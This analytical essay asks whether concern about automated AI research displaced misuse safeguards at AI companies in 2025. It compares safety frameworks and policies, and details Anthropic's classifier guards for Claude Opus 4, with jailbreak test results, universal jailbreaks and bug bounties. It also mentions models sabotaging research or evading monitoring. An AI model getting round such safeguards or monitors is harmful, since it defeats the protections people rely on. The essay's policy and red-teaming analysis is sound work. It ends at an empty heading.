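# Biology and Cyber Safeguards in 2025: Did AI Safety Still Give Priority to Misuse?

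## The claim that automated AI research displaced misuse, and what would test it

In AI safety, misuse means people deliberately using an AI model to cause harm. For example, a criminal group might use a model to help it break into company networks, or someone with little training in biology might ask one for help with a biological weapon. Automated AI research means AI systems building and improving AI, which could speed up progress beyond what human oversight can follow. In 2025, several leading AI companies introduced their first strong safeguards against biological misuse, while much safety planning turned toward automated AI research. Possibly, concern about automated research displaced concern about misuse, and the new safeguards make this harder to see.

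Misuse has a fairly settled definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for severe risks, classifies dangers by adversary. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions, and classes cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use.

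Automated AI research is harder to place in this scheme because it is a process that implies no particular bad actor. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) separates the worry that people will lose track of what the research systems are doing from the worry that capabilities will grow too fast. Either can lead to misuse. For example, a rogue employee could exploit a poorly monitored research operation, as could a misaligned AI agent. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The distinction is still useful for asking what companies prioritised in 2025, since they built their rules and teams around it.

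The argument for worrying about automation starts with the number of researchers involved. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought told Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 explainer, that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. A company whose models matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of models could help design the next. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues included such a loop among their planning assumptions, reasoning that it would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, was sceptical. He told Transformer that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own, and that more research labour would not advance progress very far without more computing power.

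The first of Erdil's objections was soon out of date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, and that the share of the company's AI research and development led by AI rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, examined the letter's reasoning and found empirical support for the claim that full automation is close, but found the case for serious risk harder to measure and more dependent on qualitative argument. Whether AI progress was speeding up was also disputed. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its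 recent models improving faster, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

Automated AI research also rose in priority because it could cause a burst of progress, which would shorten the time available to prepare for every other danger, including misuse. This suggests how it could have displaced misuse, since a planner who accepts the argument can put automation first without deciding that misuse matters less.

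### Three versions of the claim

One concern crowds out another when it takes attention, money or binding rules that the other would otherwise have had. No well-known author seems to have argued outright that automated AI research crowded out concern about misuse. The claim is a hypothesis drawn from related complaints, which mostly blame work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It has three versions, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

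Displaced attention is the loosest version of the claim. If it is true, misuse should have taken up a shrinking share of the companies' plans, public statements and research agendas in 2025, and automation a growing one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) had already criticized discussion of existential risk from AI for focusing largely on alignment. But it counts reckless deployment as misuse, along with malicious use, and its criticism predates most of the turn toward automation.

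The best experiment on displaced attention tested whether worry about existential risk from AI crowds out worry about its immediate harms, not whether automated AI research displaces misuse. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In one study, they lowered the impact people expected from immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but that result narrowly missed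 significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger study that followed did not reproduce it. The public therefore seems able to hold both worries at once. A safety team, however, has to divide a fixed number of engineers between risks, and nobody has run a similar experiment on one.

Later evidence on attention counts mildly against the displacement hypothesis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse first among the research priorities that the past year had made critical. The same list includes the problem of verifying oversight that companies have handed to AI systems. Still, adding an item to a list of priorities doesn't require giving anything up, and this list dates from July 2026.

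If automated AI research drew resources away from misuse, misuse teams inside the companies should have grown slowly or lost staff in 2025, and funders should have let work on biological threats fall behind. Some people did complain that biology was neglected. *Ajeya's Quick takes* (Ajeya, 2025), an October forum post, advised generalists to consider moving from AI safety to biosecurity because the latter was "a lot more neglected", while putting existential risk from AI at 20–30% and from biology at only 1–3%. Abbey's *a call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* made a similar judgement from inside a funder. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, another forum post, suggested that too many people had moved into AI alignment and reliability, leaving too few on biology.

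These complaints are limited evidence that automated AI research displaced misuse work. They concern protective equipment, early detection and other defences outside the AI companies, so the companies could still have been hiring rapidly for misuse safeguards. Neglect also doesn't establish displacement, since a neglected field may always have been small. The discussion around *AIxBio looks pretty bad* includes several explanations unrelated to automated research: AI work carries more status and better career prospects, and biosecurity's secrecy about hazardous information makes it hard to recruit.

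The claim that automated AI research displaced misuse is easiest to check for binding rules, because the rules are public and dated. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy that lists which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what protections each one requires. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger protections are required. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. If the claim is true of binding rules, the 2025 texts should show misuse thresholds being removed or becoming recommendations, while firm requirements increasingly focus on automated research. If a company loosened its rules on both, the cause was something other than displacement, perhaps competition.

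All three versions face the objection in the title of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post that treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as one instance of a general pattern. The Institute for Progress's concerns about automated research lend the objection some support. Its list of dangers begins with new capabilities for biological and other attacks arriving before defences, and it recommends spending on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Some attention to automation is therefore indirectly attention to misuse, which a simple count of mentions would miss. Headcounts have a similar problem, because the research team that Anthropic set up in 2025 to work on safeguards covers both misuse and misalignment.

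At least one observer in 2025 made the opposite complaint, that misuse was displacing more valuable work. When the new head of Anthropic's Safeguards team advertised for engineers in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, this observer commented that most people able to do the job could do something better, such as reducing the risk of misalignment. The commenter thought misuse through a company's own service was the smaller danger and well on the way to a cheap solution. Guarding one company's service would also do nothing about models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. The team's head endorsed alignment work but answered that good safeguards at one company influence others. The biosecurity people and this commenter can both be right, because they are talking about different groups of workers.

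### Two readings of the 2025 safeguards

Stein-Perlman (2025) recorded in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards. They may have acted because misuse was still their main concern, in which case the crowding-out claim fails, at least inside the companies. Or they may have acted because misuse was easier to address, whatever they cared about most. The claim could then still be true, because concern about misuse could have been declining even as the companies added visible safeguards.

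To operationalize a concern, or turn it into something a company can act on, requires an agreed threat, a test with an interpretable result, a safeguard that works, and a bearable cost. The procedure that Shah and colleagues describe for misuse covers most of these requirements. Analysts work out a plausible route from a model's abilities to severe harm, evaluators score the model on tasks that stand in for those abilities, engineers add protections if the score is too high, and a separate team then attacks the protections.

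By 2025, people working on biological misuse agreed on the threat, which was roughly that a model would give a novice or a small group help they could not otherwise get. They agreed enough that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could publish a common list of safeguards, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), after discussions with biosecurity experts. The threat from automated research was less concrete, and people who agreed that such research was coming still disagreed about whether it would cause an explosion of progress or merely continue the existing trend.

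Bengio and colleagues say that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. The tests had not shown that the danger was real. They led to safeguards only because the companies treated doubt as sufficient reason to act, and a company less worried about misuse might have treated the same doubt as permission to wait. For automated research, it is fairly easy to measure how much code a model writes, but much harder to decide how much is dangerous.

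Biology again had an advantage in working safeguards, because companies could use classifier guards, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a defined class of harmful content. Hacking is harder to filter because, as Anthropic acknowledges in a hiring post, legitimate security work and an attack can look almost identical. No comparable filter exists for an AI system that does research inside the company. Pistillo and colleagues argue that developers still have no method that reliably gives a model the goals they intend, and that other AI systems now do much of the checking.

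Misuse safeguards also burden a company much less than keeping people in charge of automated research. Anthropic ran its classifiers over every turn of conversation with its Opus models, which uses computing power and sometimes stops harmless users. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post described losing a chat about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because its genetically engineered inhabitants had set off the biology filter. A company can tolerate these drawbacks. Keeping people in charge of automated research slows the research itself, because as machines take over the other steps, the human step becomes the slowest and limits the whole process. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A safeguard that preserves this wait slows a company down in the research it is competing over.

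The two readings are not fully independent. Threat models and tests exist because somebody paid for them, so biological misuse was easy to address in 2025 partly because it had been a priority earlier. Finding that all four conditions held would therefore not prove that the companies' concern was shallow.

### How much a triggered safeguard can show

Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a company for which misuse was central had a 0.9 chance of switching on strong biology safeguards in 2025, and that a company that merely found misuse easy to operationalize had a 0.7 chance. Seeing the safeguards would then multiply the odds that misuse was central by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so someone who started at 50% should move to about 56%. On these numbers, the safeguards are only weak evidence that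 misuse was central, even though from outside they look like proof of the company's commitment.

Four companies did something similar, but their decisions were not independent. The companies worked from similar ideas of the threat and watched each other. The head of Anthropic's Safeguards team, who previously worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that Anthropic's actions had influenced him there. The combined factor should therefore be well below 2.7, the approximate result of applying the factor once for each company. A factor of 2.7 would take the same person from 50% to 73%.

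Better evidence would come from cases where one of the four conditions failed. For example, a company might keep a misuse safeguard even though test results are ambiguous, false alarms annoy paying customers and a rival has no such protection. If the chance of that is 0.6 when misuse is central and 0.15 when it is merely easy to guard against (again, invented numbers), the odds shift by a factor of four, and a 50% belief that misuse is central rises to 80%. Hacking is a good place to look because it is a form of misuse that lacks biology's convenient filter. The thresholds for automated research matter too. If companies weakened them as their models came close, then concern about automated research, which supposedly displaced misuse, was not producing binding rules either.

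Even this would only separate the two readings of the safeguards. Crowding out means that misuse would otherwise have received more, so the most direct evidence for it would be a record of which concern was chosen when the same engineers, computing budget or framework clause could serve only one of the two.

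## What the written safety rules treated as priorities

By mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks that covered both misuse and automated AI research. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on May 14. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) from February 4. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

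The table shows what each company called for when a model reached that company's lowest threshold in each area. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind took its security levels from the research organisation RAND, whose higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
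| Biological and similar weapons | Specified defences against misuse; security against non-state thieves | Misuse safeguards before outside release; strong security | Safety case before general release; security level 2 |
| Hacking | No threshold, only "ongoing assessment" | Misuse safeguards for outside release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use; strong security | Safety case before general release; security level 2 |
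| Automated AI research | Security against non-state thieves; a written argument about misaligned goals | Strong security | Safety case before general release; security level 3 |

### Biology had the most detailed rules

Anthropic set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic judged this by comparing what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model to what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attacker had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

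Anthropic had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could not show that a model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, even without proof that the model had reached it. ASL-3 combined a deployment standard against misuse with a security standard against theft. The deployment standard listed seven things the company had to demonstrate. For example, testers had to find that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, and the company had to find and fix breaches promptly. If Anthropic could meet neither the standard nor an interim equivalent, it had to withdraw the model. But Anthropic set no pass mark for the testing, so even this rule left a lot to judgement.

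OpenAI used two levels, High and Critical, in each of its three categories. In biology and chemistry, a model was High if it gave novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI required strong security for such a model, and it also required safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company.

Both companies wrote much less about the next level up. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 protections for these models but had not yet written them. OpenAI's Critical level covered models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without a human. If a model reached Critical in any category, OpenAI promised to halt further development until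 it had worked out adequate safeguards.

The companies wrote their most detailed protections for the level of biological capability that models were approaching, where engineers already had filters and tests to write into the rules. If concern about misuse alone had determined the detail, the worst capabilities should have had the fullest protections. This only mildly favours the view that biology got its safeguards because it was easy to operationalize, since companies doing ordinary planning would also deal with the nearest danger first.

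### Automated research required security and an unwritten argument

A model reached Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of one of the company's most junior researchers, assuming that person worked only remotely. Reaching it triggered the ASL-3 security standard but not the ASL-3 deployment standard. Anthropic also promised to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. It listed the kinds of evidence the case would use, such as evidence about alignment and monitoring, but gave no equivalent of the seven criteria for misuse.

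Safety at AI R&D-4 depended almost entirely on that argument. When Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025, it explained that the danger at this threshold came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, and generally did not depend on stolen model weights. The only protection it had specified in advance therefore mostly addressed a different problem. In Anthropic's defence, an honest argument that the risk was acceptable could be harder to produce than a set of misuse filters. But outsiders could not check in 2025 whether Anthropic was on course to meet the requirement.

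The upper threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic defined it in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run were equivalent to about 3-fold, which multiply to about 35-fold a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic saw or projected two years of such progress in one, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). Anthropic would then require at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to protect against state-level thieves, and expected to require another affirmative case.

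Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds with a simpler test, by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that could do them triggered more testing and preparation, but no automatic protections.

OpenAI required even less at its lower level, High. A model was High in self-improvement if its effect matched giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This rating required only security controls, whereas a High rating in biology or hacking also required safeguards on how people used the model. For models that could act alone over long periods, OpenAI listed a report on safeguards against misalignment as a possible further step. The Critical level was fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman AI research scientist or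 by a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's promise to halt development applied as firmly at this level as it did in biology.

Google DeepMind is the main exception to this pattern, because it recommended stronger security for models that could accelerate AI research than for models that could help with weapons or hacking. It reasoned that the poorly resourced attackers who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons probably couldn't steal a model, whereas someone who stole a model that could speed up AI research might use it to build much more powerful systems. It recommended security level 3 for models that substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for models that could automate the whole research process at a competitive cost, but stressed that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

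In February 2025, Google DeepMind still classed automated AI research as a kind of misuse. It described the threat as someone else obtaining the model and using it to build dangerous AI, so its strict security measures did little to address research that the company automated itself.

### Companies disagreed about hacking

Hacking is harder to filter than biology. Anthropic said that the right threshold and safeguards for it were unclear, and that defenders might benefit from the same abilities. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider limiting access to the most capable ones, but none of these commitments required it to hold back a model.

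OpenAI faced the same uncertainty a month earlier and still set a threshold for hacking. A model was High if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model was Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI also wanted safeguards against misalignment when it used a High model widely inside the company, because a model skilled at hacking might get around the systems monitoring it. It was therefore possible to write a hacking threshold in 2025, and Anthropic left one out of its policy partly by choice.

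xAI gave a more practical reason for treating hacking differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a nonprofit evaluator's comparison of 12 companies' frameworks, quotes its policy. For biology and chemistry, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. For hacking, it relied on the model's basic training to refuse, partly because outside assessments had found its models less skilled than a human professional. It was also still looking for "enforceable critical steps" like those it had identified for chemical and biological weapons. This is direct evidence that ease of enforcement affected which kinds of misuse got firm rules, at least at one company.

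### How far the companies agreed on the threat

Putting a concern into practice first requires agreement on the threat, and in biology the companies agreed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the rules of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found slight variations on the same central question, whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

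The companies agreed less on how to apply this threshold. All used a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but they had no shared definition of it. OpenAI compared models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with those of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. An older baseline makes a model look more dangerous, because help that people can now get elsewhere still counts as a contribution from the model. The Forum also warned that information alone might not get a novice past practical obstacles such as lack of access to a laboratory, and advised companies to treat the threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or safeguards.

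The companies agreed far less about automated research. A doubling in the speed of AI progress was roughly Anthropic's definition of its upper threshold, but Google DeepMind gave it as its example of the lower one. OpenAI's Critical threshold required progress to become five times as fast. The baselines differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap. The companies also measured different things at the lower levels, since Anthropic asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher and OpenAI asked how much it helped existing staff.

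In METR's table, 11 of the 12 frameworks dealt with chemical or biological weapons in some form, but only six named automated AI research as a threat. Meta treated automated research as something that could make other capabilities more dangerous, and took it into account when testing for those. The difference in coverage supports the idea that biology was easier to write rules about. It also counts against the claim that automated research had come to dominate the rules, since half the companies barely covered it.

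### What changed as automated research gained ground

A rule that a company wrote in 2023 can trigger a safeguard in 2025 even if the company's priorities have since changed. Anthropic (2023) gave terrorists using AI to create biological weapons as an example of catastrophic risk when it announced its first policy. The safeguards of 2025 could therefore reflect an earlier priority. What companies added, kept or dropped as automated research became more prominent is better evidence of their priorities in 2025.

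| Date and framework | Misuse | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, Anthropic 1.0 | Covered from the start | No threshold of its own |
| May 2024, Google DeepMind 1.0 | Biology and hacking covered | Covered from the start |
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | ASL-3 requirements became less prescriptive | Threshold added |
| February 2025, Google DeepMind 2.0 | Still the main subject | Classed as misuse |
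| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | CBRN-4 added | Threshold split in two |
| April 2025, OpenAI 2 | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological threats downgraded | Made a category of its own |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security narrowed | ASL-3 security narrowed |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation added; one of two hacking thresholds dropped | Given its own section; rules extended to internal use |

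The survival of CBRN-3 is weak evidence of priorities in 2025, since keeping an old clause takes almost no effort. CBRN-4 is somewhat better evidence of continuing concern because Anthropic drafted it in 2025, five months after adding its first threshold for automated research. However, it committed the company to little, because the ASL-4 protections did not yet exist. Anthropic also had a procedural reason to add it. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, the company had to confirm that the model did not need stronger protections, and it needed a higher threshold to check against.

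OpenAI's April revision looks most like self-improvement crowding out misuse, but some of its details weaken that reading. The revision removed two kinds of misuse from the tracked categories, for which OpenAI tests each major model and prepares safeguards, and added self-improvement. It also downgraded two dangers that mainly concern AI acting on its own: long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive. Self-improvement received the weakest requirements of the three tracked categories, which would be odd if OpenAI had dropped persuasion to make room for it.

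OpenAI reserved its strictest rules for tracked risks, which had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It moved nuclear weapons to a research list because nobody could fully study them outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion because it thought many of the solutions would come from society and because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. That definition required thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The requirement that a risk be measurable is some of the clearest evidence that biology's place in the rules partly reflected how easy it was to measure, although OpenAI also had to think it severe.

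In September, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) moved in the opposite direction on persuasion by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also separated automated research from misuse and required a safety case before the company used models capable of it on a large scale internally. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that these models might take undirected action and that companies were likely to build them into AI development. One priority seems unlikely to have displaced the other, since the same revision strengthened the rules on automated research and added a new kind of misuse.

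Where companies loosened their rules, they usually did so for both concerns. In May, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. This change applied to both CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4. In September, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its research threshold and a tenfold cut in attackers' costs from its hacking threshold, which gave it more discretion over each.

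All three companies also allowed themselves to weaken protections if a rival offered similar capabilities without them. OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to confirm that the rival had done this, find that lowering its safeguards did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These clauses applied equally to misuse and automated research, so competition could have weakened the rules on both.

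### Governments leaned towards misuse

Public bodies are a useful comparison because they do not sell AI models and would not be the ones harmed if research slowed. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and linked the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The change shows which risks ministers wanted people to associate with the institute, though it is weak evidence of how staff spend their time.

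The US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples did not include automated research, although, as METR notes, an earlier national security memorandum had also directed the institute to test whether models could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. Official emphasis in both countries was therefore moving towards misuse while automated research was supposedly displacing it. Governments may also have found misuse easier to act on, since risks that officials can already test are easier to demonstrate.

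The European Union treated the two concerns more equally. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, specifies four risks that signatories must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Automated research comes under loss of control, which includes models improving themselves or creating other models. For each risk, signatories must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code appeared two months before Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold and may have encouraged that change, though Flynn and colleagues credited the company's own research.

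California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, gives clearer priority to misuse, and to biology most of all. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident can qualify if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack qualifies if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so that clause does not cover an attack that a hacker directs throughout. The definition does not name automated AI research.

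The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them define their own thresholds. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Because the state enforces what a company has written, officials can check a detailed promise about biology, but if a company only promises to produce an argument about automated research, they have very little to check until that argument is written.

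## Anthropic's biology safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had applied that standard to a model. Its policy's detailed promises about misuse now applied to a product on general sale. Anthropic adopted the protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, though it never determined that the model had.

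### How Anthropic reached the decision

Anthropic had been planning the safeguards since at least October 2024. Its policy history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from that month for real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for fixing gaps quickly.

Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7, its last top model before Opus 4, far enough below CBRN-3 to release without these protections. It released the model under ASL-2, a weaker standard that relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and on security against opportunistic thieves. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on test tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or over the threshold soon. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if nobody had yet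 established that the model needed them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it wanted to have the protections ready before they became mandatory and to start finding their faults early.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic did not think it was close to the threshold.

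Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these protections. Lovely (2025) reports in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to make a dangerous virus. Anthropic was more guarded in its announcement, saying that it was still evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Its only firm finding was that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections.

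Deciding in advance is somewhat better evidence of concern about misuse than following a rule once a test triggers it, because Anthropic could have waited for the results. However, it also had a commercial reason not to wait. If its testers had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold and no safeguards had been ready, its own policy would have required it to hold the model back or improvise equivalent safeguards.

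Lovely, a journalist, objected that Anthropic had broken its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but pointed out that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for early warning signs, which the new policy lacked. Both sides described the policies correctly, and the dispute is mostly about whether a company can replace a voluntary promise before it has to fulfill it.

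### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic designed the protections against attackers with basic technical training. After consulting the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and other experts, it assumed that such a person would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months to make and use a weapon, so a single leaked answer would help them little. The main danger was a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across most questions in a harmful field.

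The policy required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter readings, which would have required it to block unlikely routes too or stop every attack, because it thought the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. It also acknowledged that nobody could put a well-founded number on the risk.

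When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company treated the standard as a commitment to change that. This turned a vague fear of biological catastrophe into an engineering problem with measurable progress. The choice of problem was reasonable, but it also made the standard much easier to meet.

### How the protections worked

The main protection was a set of classifier guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the research versions. Staff first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, for example, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many requests and answers of each kind, and software created variations by translating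 them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained the classifiers on these examples and on a large pool of harmless conversations, so that they would learn what not to block.

One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. After each new fragment of text, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. It was trained to make this prediction at every point in an answer, so it learned to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. If the estimate rose above a set limit, the system cut the answer off. Anthropic could therefore show users an answer as the model wrote it, without first checking the whole text.

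Anthropic's constitution for Opus 4 also had a middle category for uses that could be legitimate but were relevant to the threat. An organisation with a legitimate need for such material could apply for an exemption. Staff checked by hand that each applicant was genuine, had followed Anthropic's policies and had good enough information security, and then continued to monitor its use.

Because Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed, it added several ways to find them. Slower, more accurate classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards. Contractors watched public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks. A bug bounty paid outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the maximum payment.

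Once Anthropic knew of a jailbreak, it could use a language model to write many variations and then retrain its classifiers on them. The company tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing, which it split by date into two halves. Training on variations of the older half reduced the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. The retraining also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

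### What the robustness figures measured

The published results come from several versions of the classifiers. The version that people attacked hardest was neither the one that needed the least compute nor the one that Anthropic used on Opus 4.

| Version | Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | 405 invited testers, over 3,000 hours, ten questions | Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model | Many more refusals than later versions |
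| Improved research version (Sharma and colleagues) | Automated attacks new to the classifiers | Over 95% refused, against 14% without classifiers | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points; 23.7% more computing |
| Public challenge version (Anthropic) | Eight questions about chemical weapons | Of 339 testers who got past the first question, four got past all eight | More false alarms allowed than on Opus 4 |
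| Candidate for Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Successful attacks saved from earlier testing | 98.3% blocked; the prototype blocked 93.1% | "Moderate" extra computing |

The four successful testers in the public challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Most novices would probably give up well before that. Successful attacks also tended to produce vaguer answers than a model without safeguards would give, although Anthropic noted that testers had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

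The evidence for the Opus 4 classifiers is weaker. Anthropic made them smaller and aimed for fewer false alarms, and it warned that they might be less robust than the earlier results implied. The 98.3% comes from replaying old attacks, but attackers who face the new defence will try new ones. Before launch, people attacked the new classifiers through the bug bounty and other testing. They found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which Anthropic believed it could fix.

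Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. The upper end of that range is about 73 days a year. Anthropic thought this tolerable because it assumed an attacker would need help over a long period, and each fix would interrupt the work. If a few days of good advice were enough, the same safeguards would offer much less protection, and Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about this.

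### How much misuse the safeguards left out

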